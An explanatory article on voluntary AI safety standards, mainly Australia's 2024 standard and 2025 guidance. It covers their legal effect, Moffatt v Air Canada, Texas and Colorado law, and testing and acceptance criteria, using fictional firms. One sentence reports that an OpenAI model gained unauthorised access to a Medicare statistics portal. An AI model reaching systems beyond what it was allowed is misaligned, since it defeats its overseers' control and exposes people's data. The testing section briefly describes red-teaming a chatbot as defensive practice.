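# Voluntary AI safety standards and guardrail frameworks for developers and deployers

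## What these standards are and whom they address

Voluntary AI safety standards are published lists of practices for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, standards bodies and companies write them, and no law requires anyone to follow them. Their recommendations largely overlap. An organisation should name a person accountable for its AI, identify whom the AI could harm, test it before release and monitor it afterwards, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and make sure a human can intervene. The standards differ in how detailed they are, whom they address and whether anyone checks that organisations follow them.

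Since 2024, Australia's government has issued a long voluntary list of AI safety practices, proposed making a similar list compulsory, and issued a shorter voluntary list. It now plans binding rules for only the most advanced developers. The National AI Centre, part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, manages the voluntary guidance. The government set up the centre in 2021 to support and accelerate the country's AI industry (law firm Allens, *Governance doesn't stand still*, 2025), so the same office promotes AI and advises on its safe use.

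### One chatbot and the companies behind it

NewCo is a fictional company in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). It has 50 employees and an annual turnover of $3.5 million, and it sells a niche range of products to consumers. With a big product launch coming, the head of sales wants a website chatbot to handle routine questions, mostly about delivery times, returns and discount codes.

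Suppose NewCo gets its chatbot in a common way. A large AI company trains a language model on a great deal of text. An AI model is the trained component that turns an input, here a typed question, into an output, here a typed answer. On its own, the model has no information about NewCo's returns policy and no window for customers to type in. A software firm adds instructions about tone and subject, a connection to NewCo's product and order data, a chat window, and a log of conversations. The model and these additions together make up an AI system. NewCo buys the system and puts it on its website, where customers can ask when their parcels will arrive.

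Under these documents' definitions, the AI company and the software firm are both developers because each builds, trains or adapts AI. NewCo is the deployer because it uses an AI system to provide a product or service, and it would still be a deployer if only its own staff used the chatbot. The customer is a user. The sequence from the suppliers of data and models to NewCo is the AI supply chain. A diagram in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* places developers at the design, data, training, building and testing stages, and deployers at integration, deployment and monitoring. Real companies often fill both roles, as a retailer may when it retrains a model for its own purposes.

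The department gives two versions of NewCo's story. In the first, NewCo ignores the standard and launches an off-the-shelf chatbot within a week. The chatbot starts offering discounts above the agreed rate, but only to customers who give their gender as male. The customer service team, unaware of the offers, refuses to honour them. A Reddit thread goes viral and thousands of complaints follow. In the second, the head of sales first tests the system with a planned promotional discount, finds the bias, and decides that only staff should use the system for now. The department wrote the story to recommend its own standard, so it is not evidence that the standard works. It does show why deployers need guidance. NewCo did not build the chatbot, but the harm happened on its website, and a test NewCo could run itself would have caught the problem.

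The department also describes a real dispute, the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot described its bereavement fares to a customer in a way that contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

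NewCo's chatbot also illustrates general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies can build into many products. The language model behind a shop's help desk may also draft marketing emails or sort job applications elsewhere. Because these uses carry very different risks, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) recommends separate governance checks for each.

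### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Software engineers use "guardrail" to mean a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Examples include a filter that stops NewCo's chatbot from giving medical advice and a rule that blocks any message promising a discount of more than ten per cent.

In the Australian standard, a guardrail is a broad requirement on an organisation, such as testing its systems or keeping records, rather than a software filter. People meet it through policies, job descriptions, contracts and test reports. They may use a filter as one of their tools, but they still have to appoint an accountable manager and hear customers' complaints themselves. A company that has bought "AI guardrails" from a software vendor may therefore have done very little to meet the standard.

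The official texts do not fully separate the two senses of "guardrail". The long version of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) uses the engineers' sense when it mentions guardrails that make a system refuse certain tasks, and it warns that these can hardly cover every misuse. By then the centre was calling its own headings "essential practices" instead of guardrails. Each heading has numbered actions under it, such as testing a system before deploying it (5.2). These actions, which an organisation can carry out and document, are practices in the narrower sense.

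### Five kinds of document

The word "standard" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to at least five kinds of document relevant to a company like NewCo, which differ in who writes them and in whether an outside body can examine an organisation against them and certify it.

| Kind | Who writes it | Example | Can an organisation get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Governments, international organisations, professional bodies | Australia's AI Ethics Principles (2019) | No. The principles name aims, such as fairness, without a pass mark |
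| Government guidance | Departments and agencies, usually after consulting industry | Australia's 2024 standard and 2025 guidance; the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No. An organisation can only assess itself or hire someone to do so |
| Formal standards | Expert committees at national and international standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI | For some, including ISO/IEC 42001. Others contain only advice |
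| Codes of conduct | A government or industry group; companies then sign | Canada's 2023 code for advanced generative AI | Generally no. A signature is a promise, and nobody need have checked it |
| Company commitments | The companies themselves, alone or together with governments | The safety pledges that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 | No |

By this classification, Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard is not a formal standard. A government department wrote it in consultation with industry, and it comes with no certification. One of its ten guardrails is to keep records that would let a third party assess compliance, but the department did not specify who that third party might be.

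ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Independent certification firms audit organisations and issue the certificates; ISO does not issue any itself. The auditors examine an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. NewCo could hold a certificate and still have a chatbot that gives discounts only to men, although its routines should make the fault easier to find.

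The five kinds influence one another. For example, the ethical principle of fairness becomes a requirement in the 2024 standard to identify and reduce unwanted bias. In NewCo's case, it becomes a fairness measure that the chatbot fails in testing. The department also aligned its guardrails with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, partly so that Australian firms trading abroad would not face two unrelated sets of expectations.

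### The Australian documents by date

Australia's federal government published its AI Ethics Principles in 2019. The eight principles fit on one page and include fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. In 2023 the government consulted on a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. In its interim response in January 2024, the government promised to work with industry on a voluntary standard. It was also considering compulsory rules.

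The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which has ten guardrails for all organisations, was released in September 2024, though its cover is dated August. A paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings came out the same month, and Public Spectrum, a news outlet on government technology, described the two documents as parts of a single package. The department closely aligned the first nine guardrails in each set, and told organisations that the voluntary set gave an idea of what future legislation might look like. Only the tenth guardrails differed, as the voluntary one concerned engagement with stakeholders (the people and groups that a system affects), while the mandatory one would have required a conformity assessment, a check that the organisation had met the other requirements.

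On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre published the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. Officials also call it "AI6" on the launch page.

The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and paused its work on the mandatory guardrails, as Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. The article describes the guardrails as both "dumped" and "on hold". Either way, the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relied on existing regulators instead and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new systems and advise those regulators.

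*AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 release by Prime Minister Albanese and ministers Ayres and Charlton, announced "Australian Standards for AI". Despite the name, these are to be law, and the ministers expected legislation early in 2027. Most of the detail in the release concerned the power, water and location of large data centres. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department coordinates the design of the standards.

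Safety rules for AI models joined that programme on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. The planned rules cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties. The companies would have to:

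- keep security controls in place through development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- keep up with the rules as the technology changes

A new regulator could impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The duties are still only planned, and the government has given no date for the bill. Two weeks later, a parliamentary committee on AI delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations (Dynamic Business, *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

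For NewCo's chatbot, the November announcement would change the position of at most the company that trained the model, and only if that model is among the most advanced. NewCo, and probably the software firm, would still have the voluntary guidance, in addition to the general consumer, privacy and anti-discrimination law that already applies to them.

### The two lists

The 2024 standard applies to every organisation in the supply chain, but the department wrote its first version mainly for deployers. They make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI, and in consultation they had shown the greatest need for help. The department put off the more complex guidance for developers until the next version and gave deployers advice on procurement instead, so that they could pass the requirements up the chain through their contracts. In plain words, the ten guardrails are:

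1. Set up and publish a process that settles who is accountable for AI, what skills the organisation needs and how it will comply with the law.
2. Run a continuing process to find and reduce risks.
3. Protect AI systems from attack, and keep track of the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test models and systems before use, and monitor them afterwards.
5. Make sure that a human can control the system or intervene.
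6. Tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, when they are interacting with AI and when AI has generated what they see.
7. Give people whom the system affects a way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records from which an outsider could judge compliance.
10. Consult the people with a stake in the system, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

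The 2025 guidance addresses developers as well as deployers. Its six practices are:

1. Decide who is accountable, both for AI across the organisation and for each system.
2. Understand whom the AI may affect and how, plan for it, and give those people a way to complain.
3. Measure and manage the risks of each use.
4. Share essential information: keep a register of AI systems, and tell people when and how the organisation uses AI.
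5. Test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards.
6. Maintain human control, including the means to override a system or shut it down.

The centre published the six practices in two versions. *Foundations*, ten pages long, is for organisations at an early stage with AI, including small businesses and charities. It lists 30 numbered actions, 13 labelled "getting started" and 17 labelled "next steps", and the centre tells readers they need not do everything at once. *Implementation practices* is longer and is for governance professionals and technical experts. It marks practices DEV or DEP if they particularly concern developers or deployers.

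## What "voluntary" means in law and in contracts

A safety standard is voluntary when nobody has a legal duty to follow it and nobody can penalise an organisation merely for ignoring it. No regulator could fine NewCo just for ignoring both Australian documents. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources stated in the 2024 standard that it did not seek to create new legal obligations. The Commonwealth also does not guarantee that the advice is accurate or complete, and it accepts no liability for losses from relying on it. So a company that follows all ten guardrails has no official assurance that it has obeyed the law.

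A voluntary document can still matter in court. Companies can write it into their contracts, and a judge can use it to decide what a careful business would have done.

### "Must", "shall" and "should"

Much of the 2024 standard is written in mandatory language. Organisations "must" keep records of their compliance, let people challenge decisions, and repeat their risk assessments. But the department switched to "should" for testing against acceptance criteria, the conditions that organisations have set in advance for a system to meet before deployment.

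"Must" is best read here as a condition for claiming compliance, since the department describes the guardrails as what developers and deployers must do "to comply". But the department also wrote that directors must understand the risks and laws that apply to their use of AI, which describes a real legal duty. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the law requires something. The department probably used this wording because it had drafted most of the guardrails to match a proposed compulsory set.

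A year later, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre mostly used plain instructions, such as "assign", "document" and "monitor". It still used "must" occasionally, for example in the practice on how people can contest an AI decision.

Formal standards bodies define their verbs more strictly. In the drafting rules of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The two bodies use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as legislation, which is almost the reverse of the Australian usage. An auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 checks the "shall" clauses. Those clauses are not law either, and a company that does not want the certificate can ignore them.

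### The laws that apply anyway

General law applies to AI whether or not a company follows any guidance. Both Australian documents contain a table matching risks to existing laws. The 2025 version covers seven kinds of risk, shown here with examples for NewCo's chatbot.

| Risk | General laws that may apply | What could go wrong at NewCo |
|---|---|---|
| The system is not secure enough | Directors' duties, privacy law, critical infrastructure and sector rules, negligence, online safety law | A stranger gets customers' addresses out of the chatbot |
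| Misleading outputs or statements | Australian Consumer Law | The chatbot invents a longer returns period |
| Harmful outputs | Product liability and safety law, negligence, work health and safety law, criminal law, online safety law, defamation | The chatbot gives dangerous advice about using a product |
| Misuse of data, or infringement of a model or system | Copyright and other intellectual property law, privacy law, duties of confidence, contract, consumer law | A supplier trains a model on customers' chats without permission |
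| Bias, or wrong or poor-quality output | Privacy rules on accuracy, consumer guarantees, anti-discrimination law, the Fair Work Act | Men get larger discounts than women |
| Some people cannot use the system | Anti-discrimination law, the ban on unconscionable conduct, essential services obligations | A blind customer cannot use the chat window |
| Dealings with others in the supply chain | Privacy law, consumer law, rules on unfair contract terms, competition law, product liability | The software firm's standard contract puts every loss on NewCo |

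The last row and the mention of work health and safety law are new since 2024. Privacy law has also changed. People have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since 10 June 2025, and transparency rules for some automated decisions start on 10 December 2026.

The centre wrote that these laws "may" apply and cited no decided cases in its table. A manager can use the table to work out what to ask a lawyer, but it gives little idea of who would win a case.

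### Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how general law can apply to a chatbot's deployer without any AI statute. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot's answer was that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay it, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

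Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, an old ground for suing over careless statements. A claimant has to prove five things:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the claimant reasonably relied on the statement
- the claimant lost money as a result

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this test from a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada and found that Moffatt had met it. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

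People often cite the case for more than it can support. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Rivers decided the matter from written submissions by a customer without a lawyer and an airline employee. Business Law Today noted that it was not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, pointed out that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked.

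Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, but did not discuss what would have been enough. For voluntary standards, this is the most important gap in the decision. Nobody submitted an AI standard as evidence. A company that could produce its test results and monitoring logs might have made a better case, but it might still have lost because the wrong answer was on its own website.

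### In a contract or a tender

The simplest way to make a voluntary practice binding is for two companies to put it in a contract. NewCo could have the software firm promise to test the chatbot for bias before every release. If the firm skips the test and NewCo loses money, NewCo has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss, but usually not that the firm was careless. NewCo also does not need an AI statute, because a court would read the clause like any other. *Quick tips and helpful tricks* (2025), which the law firm Maddocks published after the 2025 guidance came out, advised organisations to allocate AI risk in their supplier contracts and to consider what audit rights they need.

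A promise to "comply with the guidance" may be hard to enforce. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre lets each organisation decide which risks it will tolerate, so a supplier with a high tolerance could launch a poor chatbot and still argue that it had complied. A promise to run a specified test and reach a specified score is much easier to enforce. A contract signed before the 2025 guidance came out may also still refer to the 2024 standard, unless the parties agreed that its successor would apply.

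Another limit is that contracts generally bind only the parties, so NewCo's customers could not sue the software firm for breaking its promise to NewCo. Legislators can also refuse to let companies shift certain losses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) voids most contract terms that would protect an AI developer or deployer from paying for its own unlawful discrimination.

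Governments can use the same method when they buy AI. An agency might accept bids only from suppliers that commit to a named standard. A supplier that refuses cannot win the contract, and nobody has to prove anything in court. Once the agency signs, the commitment is an ordinary contract term, and the agency would have to prove a breach. The agency, or a purchasing policy that covers it, has to add the bidding condition, because publishing voluntary guidance does not create one.

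### As evidence of care

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and so caused the harm. A voluntary standard can help prove the second element. Suppose NewCo's chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the customer is hurt. The customer's lawyer could use the 2025 guidance to show that the government had publicly advised businesses to test such systems first, and that a small company could have done so.

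That would be evidence, but the judge could still find for NewCo. The department described its 2024 standard as best practice, while negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a company may fall short of the standard and still be careful enough. A company can also follow every practice on the list and still fail to take reasonable care, because it missed an obvious danger that the list does not mention.

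Records can help either side. If NewCo has test results showing that the chatbot handled safety questions well, it can show them to the judge. But if the chatbot failed the tests and NewCo launched it anyway, the results are worse for NewCo than having none, because they prove that it knew about the failures.

Directors also owe the company a separate duty to act with due care and diligence. The centre interprets this duty as covering the assessment and governance of AI risks, including non-financial ones. Whoever brings the case must prove that a director fell short of that standard of care, and a bad result for the company is not proof by itself. The guidance might serve as a list of what a diligent board would have asked about, starting with who was accountable for the chatbot. An injured customer would normally sue the company, since the directors did not owe this duty to the customer.

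The Australian documents explain how negligence law and directors' duties could cover AI, but they cite no court that has applied either to it. The nearest example here is *Moffatt*, which concerned a careless statement rather than a failure to follow a standard.

### When a company says that it complies

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a regulator or customer has to prove that a business's statement was misleading or likely to mislead, but not that the business meant to deceive anyone. The centre's examples include misleading claims about an AI system's performance and misleading silence about a company's use of AI. A false claim to meet a safety standard would fall under the same rule.

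Regulators have already acted against false claims about AI. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay settled. The case concerned performance, but a regulator would assess a claim of compliance with a voluntary standard in much the same way, by comparing the advertisement with what the company did.

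The first guardrail of the 2024 standard calls for organisations to publish their accountability process, and Maddocks suggests that they consider making their AI policy public. But a regulator can check each published promise, which gives companies a reason to publish less. A company that does the work and publishes nothing takes less legal risk on this point than one that does the same work and describes it carelessly. Organisations can presumably reduce this risk by publishing narrow, accurate statements, such as the date and subject of a test, and avoiding general claims of safety.

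### As a statutory defence

Legislators can also give a voluntary framework legal force directly, by allowing companies that follow it to escape liability. Texas has done this in a limited way. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits several uses of AI, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company that violates it can escape liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

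- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else
- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk

The statute names one such framework, the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements NIST's general risk framework to cover systems that produce text, images and other content. Other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks also count, but the chapter does not list them or define "substantially complies".

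The company must show that it found the violation through its own review and that it was substantially following a framework. The statute does not support the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, which treats following the framework as enough, because the reference to NIST is part of a list of ways to discover a violation.

The defence also has limited value. A company that finds the problem by testing needs no framework. The attorney general must give the company notice and 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Many of the bans cover only deliberate conduct. The discrimination rule, for example, requires intent to discriminate, and worse results for one group do not prove intent by themselves. NewCo's chatbot favoured men without anyone planning it, so NewCo probably would not have broken that rule and would not need the defence. The defence also does not cover claims that customers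 bring under other laws.

Colorado went further in 2024 and then reversed course. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. A company could have defended itself by proving that it complied with a recognised risk framework designated in the act or by the attorney general, and had taken specified steps to find and correct violations. This defence would have mattered more than the Texan one because a company could have broken the Colorado rule through carelessness alone.

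The governor signed a law replacing the 2024 act on 14 May 2026, after industry complaints and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general had already agreed temporarily not to enforce the 2024 act, so courts had little chance to test the framework defence. The new act focuses on telling people when automated tools influence important decisions about them, such as those on jobs or loans, and on human review of bad outcomes. It contains no defence for following a voluntary framework. The Colorado General Assembly also specified that full compliance with the new act does not excuse a breach of any other law.

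The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 kept that date. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least another year. It also objected that the attorney general's offer to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. Enforcement may start after the act takes effect, because a federal court order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before a date two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that this hold was still in place in early October.

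### Two versions of NewCo

Suppose first that NewCo ignores the voluntary guidance, launches its chatbot untested and makes no public claims about safety. The chatbot then offers men larger discounts, which staff refuse to honour. Women who received worse offers could complain under anti-discrimination law, where the main issue would be how NewCo treated them, not whether it followed the guidance. Men who bought something because of a promised discount could argue, like Moffatt, that they had relied on a false statement. The guidance would matter mostly if the men sued in negligence, because they could use it as evidence that a careful company would have tested the chatbot first.

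Now suppose that the chatbot has harmed nobody, but NewCo's website says "We comply with the Australian Government's AI safety guidance". NewCo has no accountable manager, no test results and no way for customers to complain. The consumer regulator could act without waiting for an injury, because the misleading statement is itself the breach. The centre tells beginners they need not do everything at once, so a company that had taken most of the first steps might successfully argue that "comply" means having made a start, but NewCo has taken none of them.

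## How a guardrail becomes a practice that can be checked

The instruction "Test AI models and systems" is too broad to check. NewCo's head of sales could type three questions into the chatbot, be happy with the answers, and truthfully report that she had tested it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources therefore divided each guardrail in the 2024 standard into smaller parts, down to actions specific enough for an outsider to ask for evidence of them.

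### Guardrails, commitments and practices

The 2024 standard has three layers: ten guardrails, 23 statements that begin with "Commit to", and 116 numbered practices. One commitment in guardrail 4, on testing and monitoring, is to test the system rigorously against its acceptance criteria before deployment, document the results and decide whether to deploy. Under that commitment, practice 4.3.2 is to write a test report with specified contents. An auditor can easily ask for the report and check that it contains each item, but would struggle to judge whether a company "tests its AI".

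The department also added explanations of key concepts, advice on dealing with suppliers, and endnotes that link many practices to ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. The endnotes are helpful but not fully reliable. The endnote for practice 5.1.6, on overseeing third-party AI, cites clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. According to the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), that clause is about correcting failures to meet the standard. The department probably meant A.10.2, an annex item on allocating responsibilities.

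Some practices apply to the whole organisation and others to each AI system. In guardrail 4, the four practices under 4.1 apply to the organisation, which sets up a testing process, a way to approve test evidence, rules for managing documents, and a method for deciding which systems need regular audits. The other eleven practices apply to each system separately. NewCo, with one chatbot, would therefore have 15 pieces of work under this guardrail. A company with ten AI systems would carry out the four organisational practices once and the other eleven ten times, for a total of 114.

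The split also helps an auditor find the cause of a failure. If a company launched an untested system, either it had no testing process or a team ignored a good one, and the two faults need different fixes.

### Guardrail 4 from harm to audit

Suppose NewCo's risk assessment finds that the chatbot may offer better discounts to men. Under practice 4.2.1, NewCo has to write at least one acceptance criterion linked to that harm. The criterion should be "specific, objective and verifiable" and have a threshold at which NewCo considers the harm under control. NewCo might decide to run 500 pairs of test conversations that differ only in the customer's stated gender, and to accept a different discount in at most one pair.

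NewCo then records the criterion in a registry, with its reasons for choosing it and for thinking it adequate. If it didn't have to give reasons, a company could set the threshold at whatever its system already achieves. Everyone who develops, tests or deploys the chatbot should know the criterion, and NewCo should revise it when the system or its uses change.

Next comes a test plan that covers every criterion and specifies the methods, tools, measurements and people. The department included four pieces of technical advice here:

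- Test both the model and the complete system. The language model might treat men and women alike, while the software firm's added instruction to maximise sales leads to unequal offers.
- Use data that resembles real use and that the developer did not use in training. A system can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.
- Allow for several acceptable answers. A chatbot can correctly tell a customer about a delivery in many different words.
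- For general-purpose AI, include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. At NewCo, they might try to talk the chatbot into a 90 per cent discount.

The test report sets out the goals, the methods, the result of each test case and the causes of any failures. The testers also recommend fixes and say whether each must be made before deployment or can wait for a later release. The person accountable for the system then reviews the evidence and authorises deployment. Under practice 4.3.3, this person should first confirm that the system meets all its acceptance criteria, so a supplier's assurance that the chatbot is ready would not be enough.

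After launch, NewCo keeps measuring the chatbot against the same criteria where it can. It gives customers a way to report problems, keeps logs that an auditor can examine, and makes sure the staff who read complaints can start a remedy when NewCo owes one. If a supplier does the monitoring, the department advises putting that in an agreement.

Finally, NewCo decides whether the risk justifies a full audit and records the decision. If it decides against one, it has to record why. If it holds audits, the development team should not lead them, and the auditors need enough independence, expertise and authority to be impartial.

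An auditor can use these records to trace any harm in the risk assessment to a criterion, a test, a result and a signature. If NewCo identified a harm but never wrote a criterion for it, the auditor can easily see the gap. The records help much less with harms that nobody at NewCo thought of.

The National AI Centre reworded the testing practices in its 2025 guidance, but kept testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

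### Alarms in a warehouse

The department's most detailed example of acceptance criteria is about ManufaxCo, a fictional manufacturer. ManufaxCo has built SafeZone, a system that analyses factory video for spills, obstructions and people in unsafe areas, and that also takes spoken commands. It can fail in two costly ways. If it misses a hazard, someone may get hurt, and if it raises a false alarm, work stops for nothing. ManufaxCo therefore sets a separate criterion for each error:

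- recall = hazards detected ÷ all hazards, which must be greater than 0.9
- false discovery rate = false alarms ÷ all alarms, which must be less than 0.3

Suppose 100 hazards occur and SafeZone detects 91 of them. Its recall is 0.91, so it passes. It could also raise up to 38 false alarms and still pass, because the false share would be 38 of 129 alarms, or about 0.29. Missing nine hazards in 100 may be tolerable if the hazards are spills in an aisle, but it would be hard to defend if they are people standing under a crane. The department gives no reason for choosing 0.9 or 0.3, although practice 4.2.1 calls for such reasons.

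The recall criterion also doesn't specify how many trials to run. ManufaxCo measures recall by staging hazards, since real ones are rare. Suppose SafeZone's true recall is only 0.85, which should fail. If the testers stage 20 independent hazards, SafeZone must detect at least 19 to pass, and it has about an 18 per cent chance of doing so by luck. With 200 staged hazards, that chance falls below 2 per cent. Two companies could therefore apply the same threshold but run tests of very different strictness.

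Under ManufaxCo's other criteria, SafeZone must raise an alarm if something blocks a camera for more than 20 seconds. It must run 99.5 per cent of the time over three months, which allows about 11 hours of downtime. At least 80 per cent of staff must find it easy to use, and it must pass a privacy audit. It must also understand workers' commands with at least 90 per cent accuracy "across different accents and dialects", because workers it often misunderstands would get less protection.

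In the pilot, SafeZone raises too many false alarms. The developers find that the lighting, camera angles and wall colours differ from those in the training data, so they obtain new data and test again. Workers from multicultural backgrounds report that the system has trouble understanding them, so ManufaxCo switches to another supplier's speech model. The accountable managers approve deployment only after confirming that both fixes worked.

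SafeZone then meets all its criteria and accidents fall, until the warehouses bring in new machinery and materials. SafeZone fails to recognise the new hazards, and several near misses follow, which ManufaxCo learns about through its feedback channels. A recall test using only the old hazards would still have given a good score, so the company needed workers' reports as well as metrics.

The story illustrates the method well because each number is linked to something that could happen to a worker. It is fictional, though, so the fall in accidents is not evidence that acceptance criteria work.

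### What 99 per cent accuracy means in a shop

EcoRetail, another fictional company, has 15 shops. A supplier, FRTCo, offers it a facial recognition system that would compare each visitor's face with a large database to identify known shoplifters. FRTCo says the system is 99 per cent accurate. About 300 people a day visit the shops, so the department calculates that the system could wrongly identify three people a day (1 per cent of 300). That would be almost 1,100 a year if the shops opened every day.

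EcoRetail's staff then ask whether the system is equally accurate for everyone. They discover that the figure falls to 95 per cent for particular racial groups. The department did not calculate the effect, which depends on how many visitors belong to those groups. Assume that 60 of the 300 do, and that the 99 per cent figure applies to the other 240. The expected errors per day are:

- 60 × 0.05 = 3.0 among the groups with lower accuracy
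- 240 × 0.01 = 2.4 among everyone else

One in five visitors would then belong to the less accurately identified groups, but those groups would experience more than half of the 5.4 errors. Each person in them would face five times other visitors' risk of an error. Overall accuracy would be 98.2 per cent, not 99. If FRTCo's 99 per cent were instead an average over all 300 visitors, there would be three errors in total, all affecting the 60 people in those groups.

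Even a separate accuracy figure for each group would not tell EcoRetail how many innocent customers the system would accuse. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, whether the system reports a match or no match. An error can be a false match, where the system takes an innocent customer for someone in the database, or a miss, where it fails to recognise someone who is in it. Suppose that two of the 300 visitors are known shoplifters and the other 298 are not. These three invented systems all have an accuracy of at least 99 per cent:

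| System | Shoplifters recognised | Innocent customers matched | Accuracy | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 3 of 298 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| B | 0 of 2 | 1 of 298 | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| C, which never reports a match | 0 of 2 | 0 of 298 | 99.3% | 0% |

System C is the most accurate but is useless. The department's figure of three wrongly identified people a day is therefore the worst case for innocent customers, where every error is a false match.

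It also matters whether the supplier counts errors per comparison or per visitor. If the database holds 1,000 faces, 300 visitors a day mean 300,000 comparisons. A system that makes a false match in one of every 100,000 comparisons would produce about three false matches a day. A larger database would produce more. So would a setting that accepts weaker resemblances, though it would also catch more shoplifters.

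A useful acceptance criterion for EcoRetail would limit the number of false matches per 1,000 innocent visitors. The limit would apply to each demographic group separately, measured with the database and settings the shops intend to use. A second criterion would set the minimum share of known shoplifters the system must recognise, to rule out systems like C.

In the department's story, EcoRetail rejects FRTCo's system before writing any criteria, because of the legal risks, the harm to wrongly identified customers and the likely damage to its reputation. FRTCo cannot say where its data came from or how well the data represents different groups, and staff decide that any gain in safety would not justify the surveillance. EcoRetail learns of the racial disparity from a question that staff ask during consultation under guardrail 10, before anyone has run a test.

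### Would two auditors agree?

A process requirement covers what an organisation does, such as writing a test plan, while an outcome requirement covers the result, such as a maximum rate of false alarms. None of the 116 practices in the 2024 standard includes a numerical threshold, and the figures for SafeZone come from an example. The department instead used a process requirement, practice 4.2.1, to make each organisation set its own outcome requirements.

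One way to judge such practices is to ask whether two competent auditors examining the same company would reach the same verdict. The answers below are predictions based on the wording, not results of a trial.

| Practice or criterion | Main evidence | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The accountable person authorises deployment (4.3.3) | A signature and date | Almost certainly |
| The development team does not lead the audit (4.5.1) | The names of the auditors and developers | Very probably |
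| The organisation keeps an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems (9.1.1) | The inventory | Yes on whether it exists. On whether it is complete, only if both look for unlisted systems |
| "Appropriately empowered and skilled people" fill the accountable roles (1.1.2) | Job descriptions and training records | Often not |
| Acceptance criteria adequately control each harm (4.2.1) | The registry and the reasons in it | Yes on whether the criteria exist, often not on whether they are adequate |
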